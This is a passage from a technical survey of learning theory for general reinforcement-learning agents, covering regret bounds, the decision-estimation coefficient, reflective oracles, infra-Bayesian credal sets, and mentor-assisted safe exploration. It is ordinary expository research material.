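4. It discards a hypothesis once its accumulated errors are too large to be bad luck.

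The number of mistakes is of order $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$ times logarithmic factors. For 100 environments, with the same discount and tolerance as before, the fraction equals 100,000. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, and a 5 percent chance of failure, the guaranteed bound exceeds 100 trillion steps. This finite-time bound is valid, but it is too large for a designer to rely on for any real machine.

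The factor $N$ is unavoidable for some classes of environments. Lattimore and colleagues describe a class of $N$ environments with $N$ actions, where a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Testing one action reveals almost nothing about the others, so the agent has to test them all. For finite MDPs, though, the general bound grows exponentially with the number of states, while the true dependence is at most quadratic, because what an agent learns about one state rules out many MDPs at once.

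Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL explores irrationally. It may investigate an option worth between 0 and 0.3 when another is certain to be worth 0.9, because the first is more uncertain. They combine MERL's rule for discarding hypotheses with optimistic choices, so that the agent investigates only options that might be best. They prove the same kind of bound for an agent that maximizes only the next reward, and conjecture it for agents that look further ahead.

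### Infinite classes

A version of MERL also handles *compact* classes of environments, which can be infinite. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. Finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover a compact class, so the algorithm treats each ball as one hypothesis, and the number of balls replaces $N$.

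For example, a slot machine's unknown chance of paying can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, but ten balls of radius 0.05 cover them all. Covering the possible combinations of chances for ten such machines takes at least $10^{10}$ balls, so the bound again grows exponentially with the number of separate unknowns.

For some classes of environments that are not compact, including the class of all computable environments, no agent has a finite bound on its mistakes. This applies even to the agents that become optimal in the class of all computable environments in the long run.

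### The case for requiring regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has built a research programme around guarantees of this kind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned with its users. Kosoy starts from AIXI and regards its lack of a regret bound as one of its main defects.

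Her central argument is that an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. Learning which environment is the true one therefore means approaching optimal behaviour in it, and a regret bound measures how fast this happens. If we expect an AI to learn human values, we need to know that it can do so in a practical amount of time.

She also argues that optimality under a prior is not enough. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one, and without a guarantee for individual environments we have no reason to expect the agent to do well here. As a further hint, she notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code and design rockets.

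Kosoy accepts that real environments contain traps, but she blames the usual definition of regret for the lack of useful regret bounds in them, and she looks for better definitions. One option is to compare the agent only with policies that it can discover safely. Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that first rules out every action that would be disastrous in some possible environment, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. This fails in the example of the two mirrored doors, because the agent rules out both. Another approach is to give the agent help from a mentor.

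Excluding traps does not guarantee fast learning either. Kosoy's example is a game in which the agent types a 20-bit password, one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one leads to reward. The game has a short description and takes only 20 steps if the agent knows the password, but an agent that does not know it needs about 10 million steps on average. With a 40-bit password, it needs about 22 trillion. So no regret bound can grow only moderately with the description length and the diameter, even if every mistake is recoverable.

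Kosoy suggests treating the password as pure randomness, which no method could infer, and requiring fast learning only for the structured part of the description. She has formulated possible bounds of this kind but has not proved them.

A more practical objection is that the known bounds cover only very simple worlds. If 20 objects can each be in 10 states, the world has $10^{20}$ states, and even the lower bound for general MDPs is impractically large. Kosoy accepts this objection and proposes describing environments in languages that build them from parts, much as laws do for the panel of buttons. She also thinks it plausible that deep learning already learns efficiently over a suitable class of structured environments, but nobody has proved this.

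### The decision-estimation coefficient

A single number that measures how hard an environment class is to learn would help. Classification has such a number, the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, which determines how many labelled examples a learner needs. Kosoy listed finding a counterpart for reinforcement learning as an open problem, and later added that Foster and his co-authors had made significant progress on it.

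Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, consider a learner that acts for $T$ rounds. In each round it chooses a policy $\pi$, follows it to the end of the round, and sees the result. Let $f_\nu(\pi)$ be the expected reward of $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ during one round, and $\pi_\nu$ the best policy for $\nu$. For a current guess $\hat\nu$ about the environment, the *decision-estimation coefficient* of the class $M$ is

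$$\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(M,\hat\nu)=\min_{p}\,\max_{\nu\in M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Bigl[f_\nu(\pi_\nu)-f_\nu(\pi)-\lambda\,D^2\bigl(\nu(\pi),\hat\nu(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The formula describes a game in which the learner picks a probability distribution $p$ over policies and an opponent then picks the true environment $\nu$. The first two terms are the learner's regret. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently $\nu$ and the guess $\hat\nu$ predict the outcome of the round, and so how much the round reveals about an error in the guess. $\lambda$ sets how much regret the learner will accept in exchange for information. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose a $p$ that gives either low regret or a lot of information.

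The password game has a large coefficient. Suppose each round is one attempt at a 20-bit password, and the guess is that no password works. However the learner spreads its attempts, some password gets a probability of at most one in a million, and the opponent makes that the correct password. The learner then almost certainly earns nothing and sees exactly what it expected. Even with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the coefficient is at least 0.998, where the most a learner can lose in a round is 1.

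The coefficient leads to both a lower and an upper bound on regret. Up to constants, logarithms and a technical restriction to environments near the guess, they are

$$\max_\lambda\,\min\{\mathrm{dec}_\lambda\cdot T,\;\lambda\}\;\le\; R_T\;\le\;\min_\lambda\,\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\lambda\cdot T,\;\lambda\ln|M|\},$$

where $|M|$ is the number of environments in a finite class. An algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions achieves the upper bound. It estimates the environment from all its data, uses the estimate as $\hat\nu$, and draws its next policy from the distribution that solves the game. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on the theory, emphasises that the same quantity limits what any learner can achieve and determines how much this one should explore.

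With $A$ slot machines, the coefficient is about $A/\lambda$. For 10 machines, a million rounds and a class of a million environments, the lower bound is about 3,200 and the upper bound about 11,800. The number of hypotheses enters only through its logarithm, here 13.8, because the coefficient measures the loss from experiments separately. The general bound for MERL has a factor of a million instead, because it has to cover classes in which every hypothesis needs its own experiment.

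Foster and colleagues derive lower bounds for many classes in this way:

| Environment class | Lower bound on regret | Best possible, up to logarithms and round length? |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ slot machines | $\sqrt{AT}$ | yes |
| actions whose reward is linear in $d$ features | $\sqrt{dT}$ | no, the true rate is $d\sqrt T$ |
| actions in $d$ dimensions, with similar rewards for similar actions | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | yes |
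| MDPs with $S$ states and $H$ steps per round | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | yes |
| MDPs whose optimal action values are linear in $d$ features | $2^d$ | yes |
| the same, but deterministic | $d$ | yes |

The last two rows show how much learnability depends on the class of environments. With 30 features, the lower bound is 30 if the environment is deterministic and about a billion if it is random.

The two bounds differ by a factor of $\ln|M|$, which comes from estimating the environment and can be large for rich classes. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) closes several of the gaps with a modified coefficient. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) still describes the exact trade-off between estimating and deciding as largely unsolved. It adds that if an adversary may change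 the environment between rounds, the coefficient for MDPs is often so high that the bounds are vacuous.

The theory is more developed for some simpler problems. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) concerns learners that do not observe their reward directly. It connects the coefficient with an older measure of information, so known regret bounds for such problems also apply to an algorithm designed around the coefficient.

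For a general agent, the most restrictive assumption is that every round starts over. If the agent faced the two mirrored doors again each morning, it would lose at most one day's reward and choose correctly from then on. An agent with a single life has only one round, so the bounds are not useful. Foster and colleagues also assume that the true environment is in the class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing hypotheses that leave some probabilities unspecified.

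## What can be guaranteed when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses?

Almost every positive theorem so far assumes realizability. Without it, a Bayesian agent can lose forever while growing more certain of a false hypothesis. Theorists have recovered some guarantees in two ways. One is to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains other agents as powerful as the learner, which guarantees convergence to an approximate equilibrium but gives no rate of convergence. The other is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the world, which gives regret bounds against a weaker benchmark.

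A real agent can hardly satisfy realizability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy point out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it. A family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to use. Realizability can fail even for ideal learners when the environment contains other agents. AIXI's class contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. A world that contains a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's class.

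### Certain and wrong

In the game of *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher earns 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise, and the opponent earns the reverse. Suppose the matcher is a Bayesian agent with three hypotheses, under which the opponent shows heads with probability 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 in every round, independently of the past. The agent starts with equal weights on the hypotheses and plays heads whenever both sides seem equally likely. The real opponent runs a copy of the agent's program to predict its next move, then shows the other side.

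In the first round, the agent plays heads and the opponent shows tails. Tails now seems slightly more likely, so the agent plays tails and the opponent shows heads. The opponent has now shown each side once, and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 rounds, the agent has lost every one. It has also seen 500 heads and 500 tails, so it is more than 99.9999 percent certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin, and it expects to win half of the remaining rounds.

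Bayes' rule favours the hypothesis that gives the observed data the highest probability, here the fair coin, even if another hypothesis would lead to better actions. Adding the hypothesis "the opponent alternates" would not help, because the opponent would run the new program and again show the other side.

An agent's beliefs may also never settle if all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of about 100 heads or tails is typical, which gives odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. The surplus keeps changing sign, so the agent swings repeatedly from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

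If some hypothesis is close to the truth, a regret bound can include the error. An error that adds 0.01 to regret per step adds 10,000 over a million steps. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically require the hypothesis to be accurate in every state, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever and learn about one another. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and in an approximate, or $\varepsilon$-Nash, equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each one's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called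 a *grain of truth*.

The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies are best responses to their beliefs, so the class of strategies they consider must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The example class contains all strategies that cooperate until some step $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. Against such opponents, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. This response is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. It loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates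 first and then repeats the opponent's last move.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategies doesn't solve the problem. If we add player 1's best response to player 2's hypotheses, player 2's beliefs change, so its best response may change. We then have to add the new response to player 1's hypotheses, which may change player 1's best response, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

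### Reflective oracles

An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer alone. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program may toss coins, and it may also query the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, it answers yes.
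- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, it answers no.
- Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The third rule removes the paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows a random answer in that case. If the threshold is 0.7, the oracle has to answer yes 30 percent of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

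Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. In effect, it can divide the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs in any proportion.

With such an oracle, a Bayesian agent can belong to its own class of hypotheses:

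1. **It can estimate any program's output probabilities.** It asks about the threshold 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval.
2. **It can form its beliefs.** A program with access to the oracle can average the predictions of all such programs, so the Bayesian mixture is itself in the class.
3. **It can choose the best action.** For two actions with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_1-V_2+1)/2$ and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action.

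If the two values are exactly equal, increasingly precise estimates might never establish the tie, but the oracle still returns an answer, and either action is optimal. Leike and colleagues thus obtain a class that contains all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. They also prove that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close its approximation is.

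### Convergence to equilibrium

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses this class to solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which the 2016 paper left partly unsolved. If the players know which game they are repeating, can see one another's actions and share a reflective oracle, purely Bayesian players come to play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads or tails at random, each about half the time. They are not designed to randomise, but when heads and tails have the same expected value, the oracle's random answers determine the choice.

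Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no rich class could have a grain of truth. One assumption of John Nachbar's theorem is that for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy always picks an action that the random one takes with non-negligible probability. The oracle class violates this assumption. One of its strategies does the opposite, at step $t$, of what the oracle predicts for the $t$-th program on a list of all programs, so no deterministic program can imitate it forever.

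Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that convergence fails if small random real numbers shift the rewards, because exact ties then have probability zero and rational players stop randomising. This result does not apply to the theorem of Wyeth and colleagues, because their class is countable and so excludes almost all such shifts. Their theorem therefore depends on exact ties, which the oracle can create by how it treats programs that never finish.

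If the players do not know the game, Bayesian learning is not enough to ensure that they play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins the two thirds of rounds in which the pennies match, but could win every round by always showing heads. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Although both players have a grain of truth, neither experiments, because under their dogmatic priors any change of policy probably leads to zero reward forever.

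Agents that keep exploring can avoid this outcome. To each agent, the game and all the other agents form a single environment, which belongs to the agent's hypothesis class if all the agents share the oracle. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean over this class, so the expected gap between the agent's value and that of a best response tends to zero. Once the expected gap is 0.001, for example, the gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 1 percent. In any computable game, the probability that all the agents are within $\varepsilon$ of their best responses therefore tends to 1, even if they did not initially know that other agents existed.

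The theorem gives no rate, and it covers only the histories that occur, so the agents may respond badly in situations they never reach. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting forever is also an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They consider this assumption more reasonable when an agent only has to predict itself, as with Self-AIXI and AIQI.

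### Agents that are part of their own hypotheses

In these results, an agent still treats its own policy as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation with agents that consider *universes*, each describing the agent together with its environment. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

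Suppose two copies of the same agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives prior probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's action always matches its own, and the rest to independent opponents. Let $m$ be the probability that an independent opponent defects forever against a player who always defects. As long as both copies defect, the matching hypothesis predicts every round correctly, and its probability approaches

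$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}.$$

In this example the copies come to cooperate if $\alpha > m/(1+m)$, or equivalently if the fraction above exceeds one half. With $m = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the fraction approaches 0.63 and they switch to cooperation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it approaches only 0.31 and they keep defecting. An ordinary Bayesian agent could also learn to cooperate here, but only by falsely believing that its action causes the other's.

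Mutual cooperation in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's action stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and its experience does not contradict those beliefs. They prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if they have a grain of truth and meet a further condition on their uncertainty. In unknown environments, however, this guarantee rules out almost nothing, because they also prove that any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. An agent may believe, for example, that every deviation would be catastrophic.

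To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct a *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers queries about one universal mixture instead of about arbitrary programs. Each query is whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$. The mixture averages over programs that can themselves query this oracle. This definition is circular, but they prove that a consistent version exists.

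Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor never fills in arbitrary outputs for programs that do not finish, so it is closer to Solomonoff's method. But all agents must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead because they may make only a bounded number of queries for each action. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning.

Meulemans and colleagues also weaken the original convergence theorem for Self-AIXI, by showing that its "sensible off-policy" assumption fails for Solomonoff's mixture.

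### Hypotheses that leave some things open

An agent with a reflective oracle still needs a complete and exact hypothesis about its world. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel developed, drops this requirement. A hypothesis becomes a *credal set*, a closed convex set $\kappa$ of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\,\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\left[r(a,b)\right].$$

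Here $b$ is the unknown state of the world and $r(a,b)$ is the reward. We can assume the sets are convex and closed, because adding averages and limits of distributions to a set never changes the worst case.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A bet pays \$100 if a ball of the chosen colour is drawn. People usually value a bet on either colour less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red for that urn can explain this, because the values of the bets on red and black would add up to \$100 for each urn. Suppose the credal set for the second urn allows any probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the rule, each bet on that urn is then worth \$40, while each bet on the first urn is worth \$50.

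The rule can also give an agent a reason to randomise. In matching pennies against an unknown opponent, always showing heads has a worst case of 0, and so does always showing tails. Tossing a fair coin wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent shows, as long as the opponent cannot predict the toss. A Bayesian agent never needs the coin, because against any single distribution, always showing one side does at least as well as tossing.

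Credal sets are most useful when an agent can learn some regularities but not others. Kosoy describes a traffic controller for a town where residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, each through a different crossing. The expected total number of trips is constant and can be learned, but the split between the destinations changes unpredictably and may even depend on the lights. Suppose the lights for these drivers are red for 30 seconds and green for 60 at the beach crossing, and the reverse at the cinema crossing. The average wait is then 5 seconds at the beach crossing and 20 at the cinema crossing, so the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema. With 45 seconds of each colour at both crossings, the average wait is 11.25 seconds whatever the residents choose.

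### Regret against the worst case

Appel and Kosoy turn this decision rule into a learning guarantee. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The hypothesis is true if the environment always draws its observations from some distribution in that set. The environment may switch distributions at every round, and may even do so in response to the agent's past actions. Write $f^M(a)$ for the worst-case expected reward of action $a$. The regret after $T$ rounds is

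$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\left(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]\right),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the environments for which $M$ is true. Low regret means that the agent earns nearly as much as $M$ could have guaranteed it if it had known $M$ from the start.

An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class gets close to the best guarantee that any true hypothesis in the class provides. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads with a probability that varies arbitrarily between 0.7 and 0.9. Every hypothesis with a fixed probability is false, but "heads has a probability of at least 0.7" is true, and it guarantees the matcher 7,000 wins on average in 10,000 rounds, minus the regret. "Anything can happen" is also true, but it guarantees only 5,000.

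The learning algorithm extends Estimation-to-Decisions, which chooses actions by weighing regret against information. The extended version measures how far the agent's estimate lies outside a hypothesis's set, so an estimate inside the set does not count against the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy produce these estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. The odds therefore cannot keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because its bettor would eventually own more than the total.

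Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Without this bettor, the market could keep predicting a reward of 0.9 for an action whose actual reward is 0.8, because 0.9 is consistent with a true hypothesis that guarantees only that the reward is at least 0.7.

For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, the resulting bound is

$$\mathrm{REG}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})+\sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\ln\tfrac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}},$$

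where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient for credal sets and $\delta$ is the probability that the estimates go wrong. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.001$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0038. If the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$, the bound is about 15,000, or 1.5 percent of the maximum reward.

The coefficient also separates learnable classes from unlearnable classes. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimation errors grow more slowly than $T$, regret grows at most as a power of $T$ below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound. The exact rate often remains open. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound on regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$.

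For finite MDPs with uncertain transitions, $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy give an algorithm with regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the new bound is about 158,000, compared with about 215,000 for the earlier one on the same scale. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in this setting.

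The benchmark is deliberately weaker than the best policy in hindsight, the one that would have done best against the choices the environment actually made. For some of these MDPs, regret against that policy must grow exponentially with episode length.

### Larger classes or weaker hypotheses

Enlarging the hypothesis class gives stronger guarantees when the assumptions hold. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies follows a complicated computable pattern and ignores what the agent does. A Thompson sampler with a reflective oracle eventually wins almost every round, while an agent whose only true hypothesis is "anything can happen" may never win more than half. If the opponent's strategy lies outside the oracle class, the sampler has no guarantee, but the second agent still wins half the rounds on average by tossing a coin.

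The regret bounds for credal sets hold after any finite number of rounds, whereas the oracle results hold only in the limit. However, the bounds require each hypothesis to allow the same set of distributions for a given action in every round. If one wrong action could ruin all later rounds, a true hypothesis must allow for ruined rounds from the start. Its worst-case reward may then be close to zero for every action, in which case low regret against it guarantees almost nothing. The designer still has to supply hypotheses that are weak enough to be true and strong enough to guarantee a useful reward.

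## Can an agent be guaranteed to avoid disaster while it learns?

There is no general guarantee that an agent will avoid disaster while it learns if it must also become optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent eventually tries everything it keeps getting the chance to try, including things that may destroy it. Theorists have proved safety results for agents with more modest aims, such as doing as well as a mentor (a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action in its place). These results depend on how safe the mentor is, or on how much weight the agent's prior gives to dangers the agent has never seen.

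### Why an optimal agent tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved the negative result for events of any kind. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps returning to situations in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The plan must have a fixed length, and a program must be able to recognise these situations and carry out the plan. If no such plan and situations exist, the event has *become inaccessible*.

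The theorem assumes that the true environment $\mu$ contains no heaven. This means that no course of action brings the agent's value close to the maximum of 1 in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

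For example, suppose a robot passes a high-voltage cabinet every day, and each touch has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. The proof shows that the robot cannot give up touching the cabinet:

1. Suppose the robot touches the cabinet three times and then never again.
2. Consider a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth touch, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program for this world needs only the program for the true world and a counter, so the second world is computable.
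3. Without a fourth touch, the robot sees the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it could get a value of 1 each time it passes the cabinet, but its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap therefore returns every day, and the robot is not strongly optimal in the second world.
4. The same argument applies to any other number of touches, so a strongly optimal robot never stops for good while it survives. The chance of surviving 1,000 touches is about 0.004 percent, and the chance of surviving all of them is zero.

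The proof uses induction for plans of several steps. If the robot completes the first four steps of a plan infinitely often, it must also take the fifth infinitely often, because that step might open heaven.

A similar theorem covers weak optimality, but only for opportunities that make up a positive share of all steps. A daily walk past the cabinet qualifies, but visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on do not. Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, which Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in worlds with a heaven. AIQI does too, because it never stops exploring at random.

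### How much the theorem proves

The assumption about heaven is mild. It allows an occasional reward of 1, and even a world that gives a reward of 0.99 at every step satisfies it, because the reward in heaven would still be 0.01 higher. It does exclude a world whose designers choose to give the agent nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that recognised it was in such a world could stop exploring, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that stopping would amount to freezing its policy.

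The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, which they call incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself. The formal definition is broader, though. Suppose engineers keep improving the cabinet's insulation, so that the first touch destroys the robot with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. These chances add up to 1/2, so the robot survives infinitely many touches with probability at least 1/2. Because the probability of destruction falls toward zero, destruction counts as inaccessible, although the robot has lost none of its abilities. The theorem therefore proves that if an optimal agent survives, the danger must have receded, since the agent will not avoid a lasting danger by its own caution. It doesn't prove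 that every optimal agent ends up destroyed or helpless.

The theorem also doesn't bound when the fatal attempt happens, so it may come very late. The proof depends on an environment class so large that, for every untried action, it contains a world where that action leads to very high reward. An agent whose class excludes those worlds can stop exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for dangerous environments. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although he might therefore be missing a great opportunity for the rest of his life. They consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring similarly reasonable.

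### Exploring only through a mentor

Their alternative is Mentee, an agent that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it estimates for every $m$ how much it would learn about both if the mentor acted for the next $m$ steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action, as Inq does when not exploring.

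If both priors have finite entropy and include the truth, and the effective horizon is bounded, then with probability 1:

- the probability that Mentee asks for help tends to zero;
- Mentee's value is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's.

As in the proof for Inq, Mentee eventually runs out of reasons to explore. By then it correctly predicts both the results of its own policy and what would happen if the mentor took over. Because it chooses the policy with the highest expected value, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

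In an experiment on a 10 by 10 grid, each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than the learning agents Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and it asked for help on about 6.7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

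The theorem doesn't guarantee that Mentee avoids traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it isn't exploring, it may enter a trap because it has generalised wrongly from what it has seen. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee would still hold if Mentee were in a trap, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over at Mentee's current position.

### An advisor who never enters traps

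Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound, which does count the losses from traps. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor. The advisor must be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run;
- it takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

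The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and the advisor's behaviour in it. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, but before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under one of these hypotheses, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

With the mirrored doors, no policy can have low regret in both worlds without help, but the agent needs to delegate only once to learn which world it is in. If the agent samples the world in which the left door leads to heaven, it delegates the choice, because in the other world a sane advisor would never choose left. The door the advisor chooses then shows the agent which world it is in.

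Kosoy's agent uses the advisor to learn which actions are safe and its own experience to learn which of those are best. Always delegating would not work. On a row of slot machines, no action is a trap, so an advisor who picks at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for a small enough $\varepsilon$, but copying it gives linear regret.

A discount factor $\gamma$ has a time scale of approximately $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The total regret is of order $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $h^{1/4}$. Ignoring other factors, a time scale of 100 million steps gives a regret of about a million units of reward, or 1 percent of the maximum, and about 100 delegations. But the other factors are large. The regret bound grows as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses and a constant of 1, it guarantees nothing for time scales below about a trillion steps. The proof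 also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A robot in the real world will probably never meet exactly the same state twice, so it needs to judge when a new situation resembles an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem with survival as the only goal. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from a mentor's choices.

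The *local generalization* assumption limits the harm of copying the mentor's action from a similar situation. If the agent is in situation $x$ and copies what the mentor did in $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$, where $L$ is a constant.

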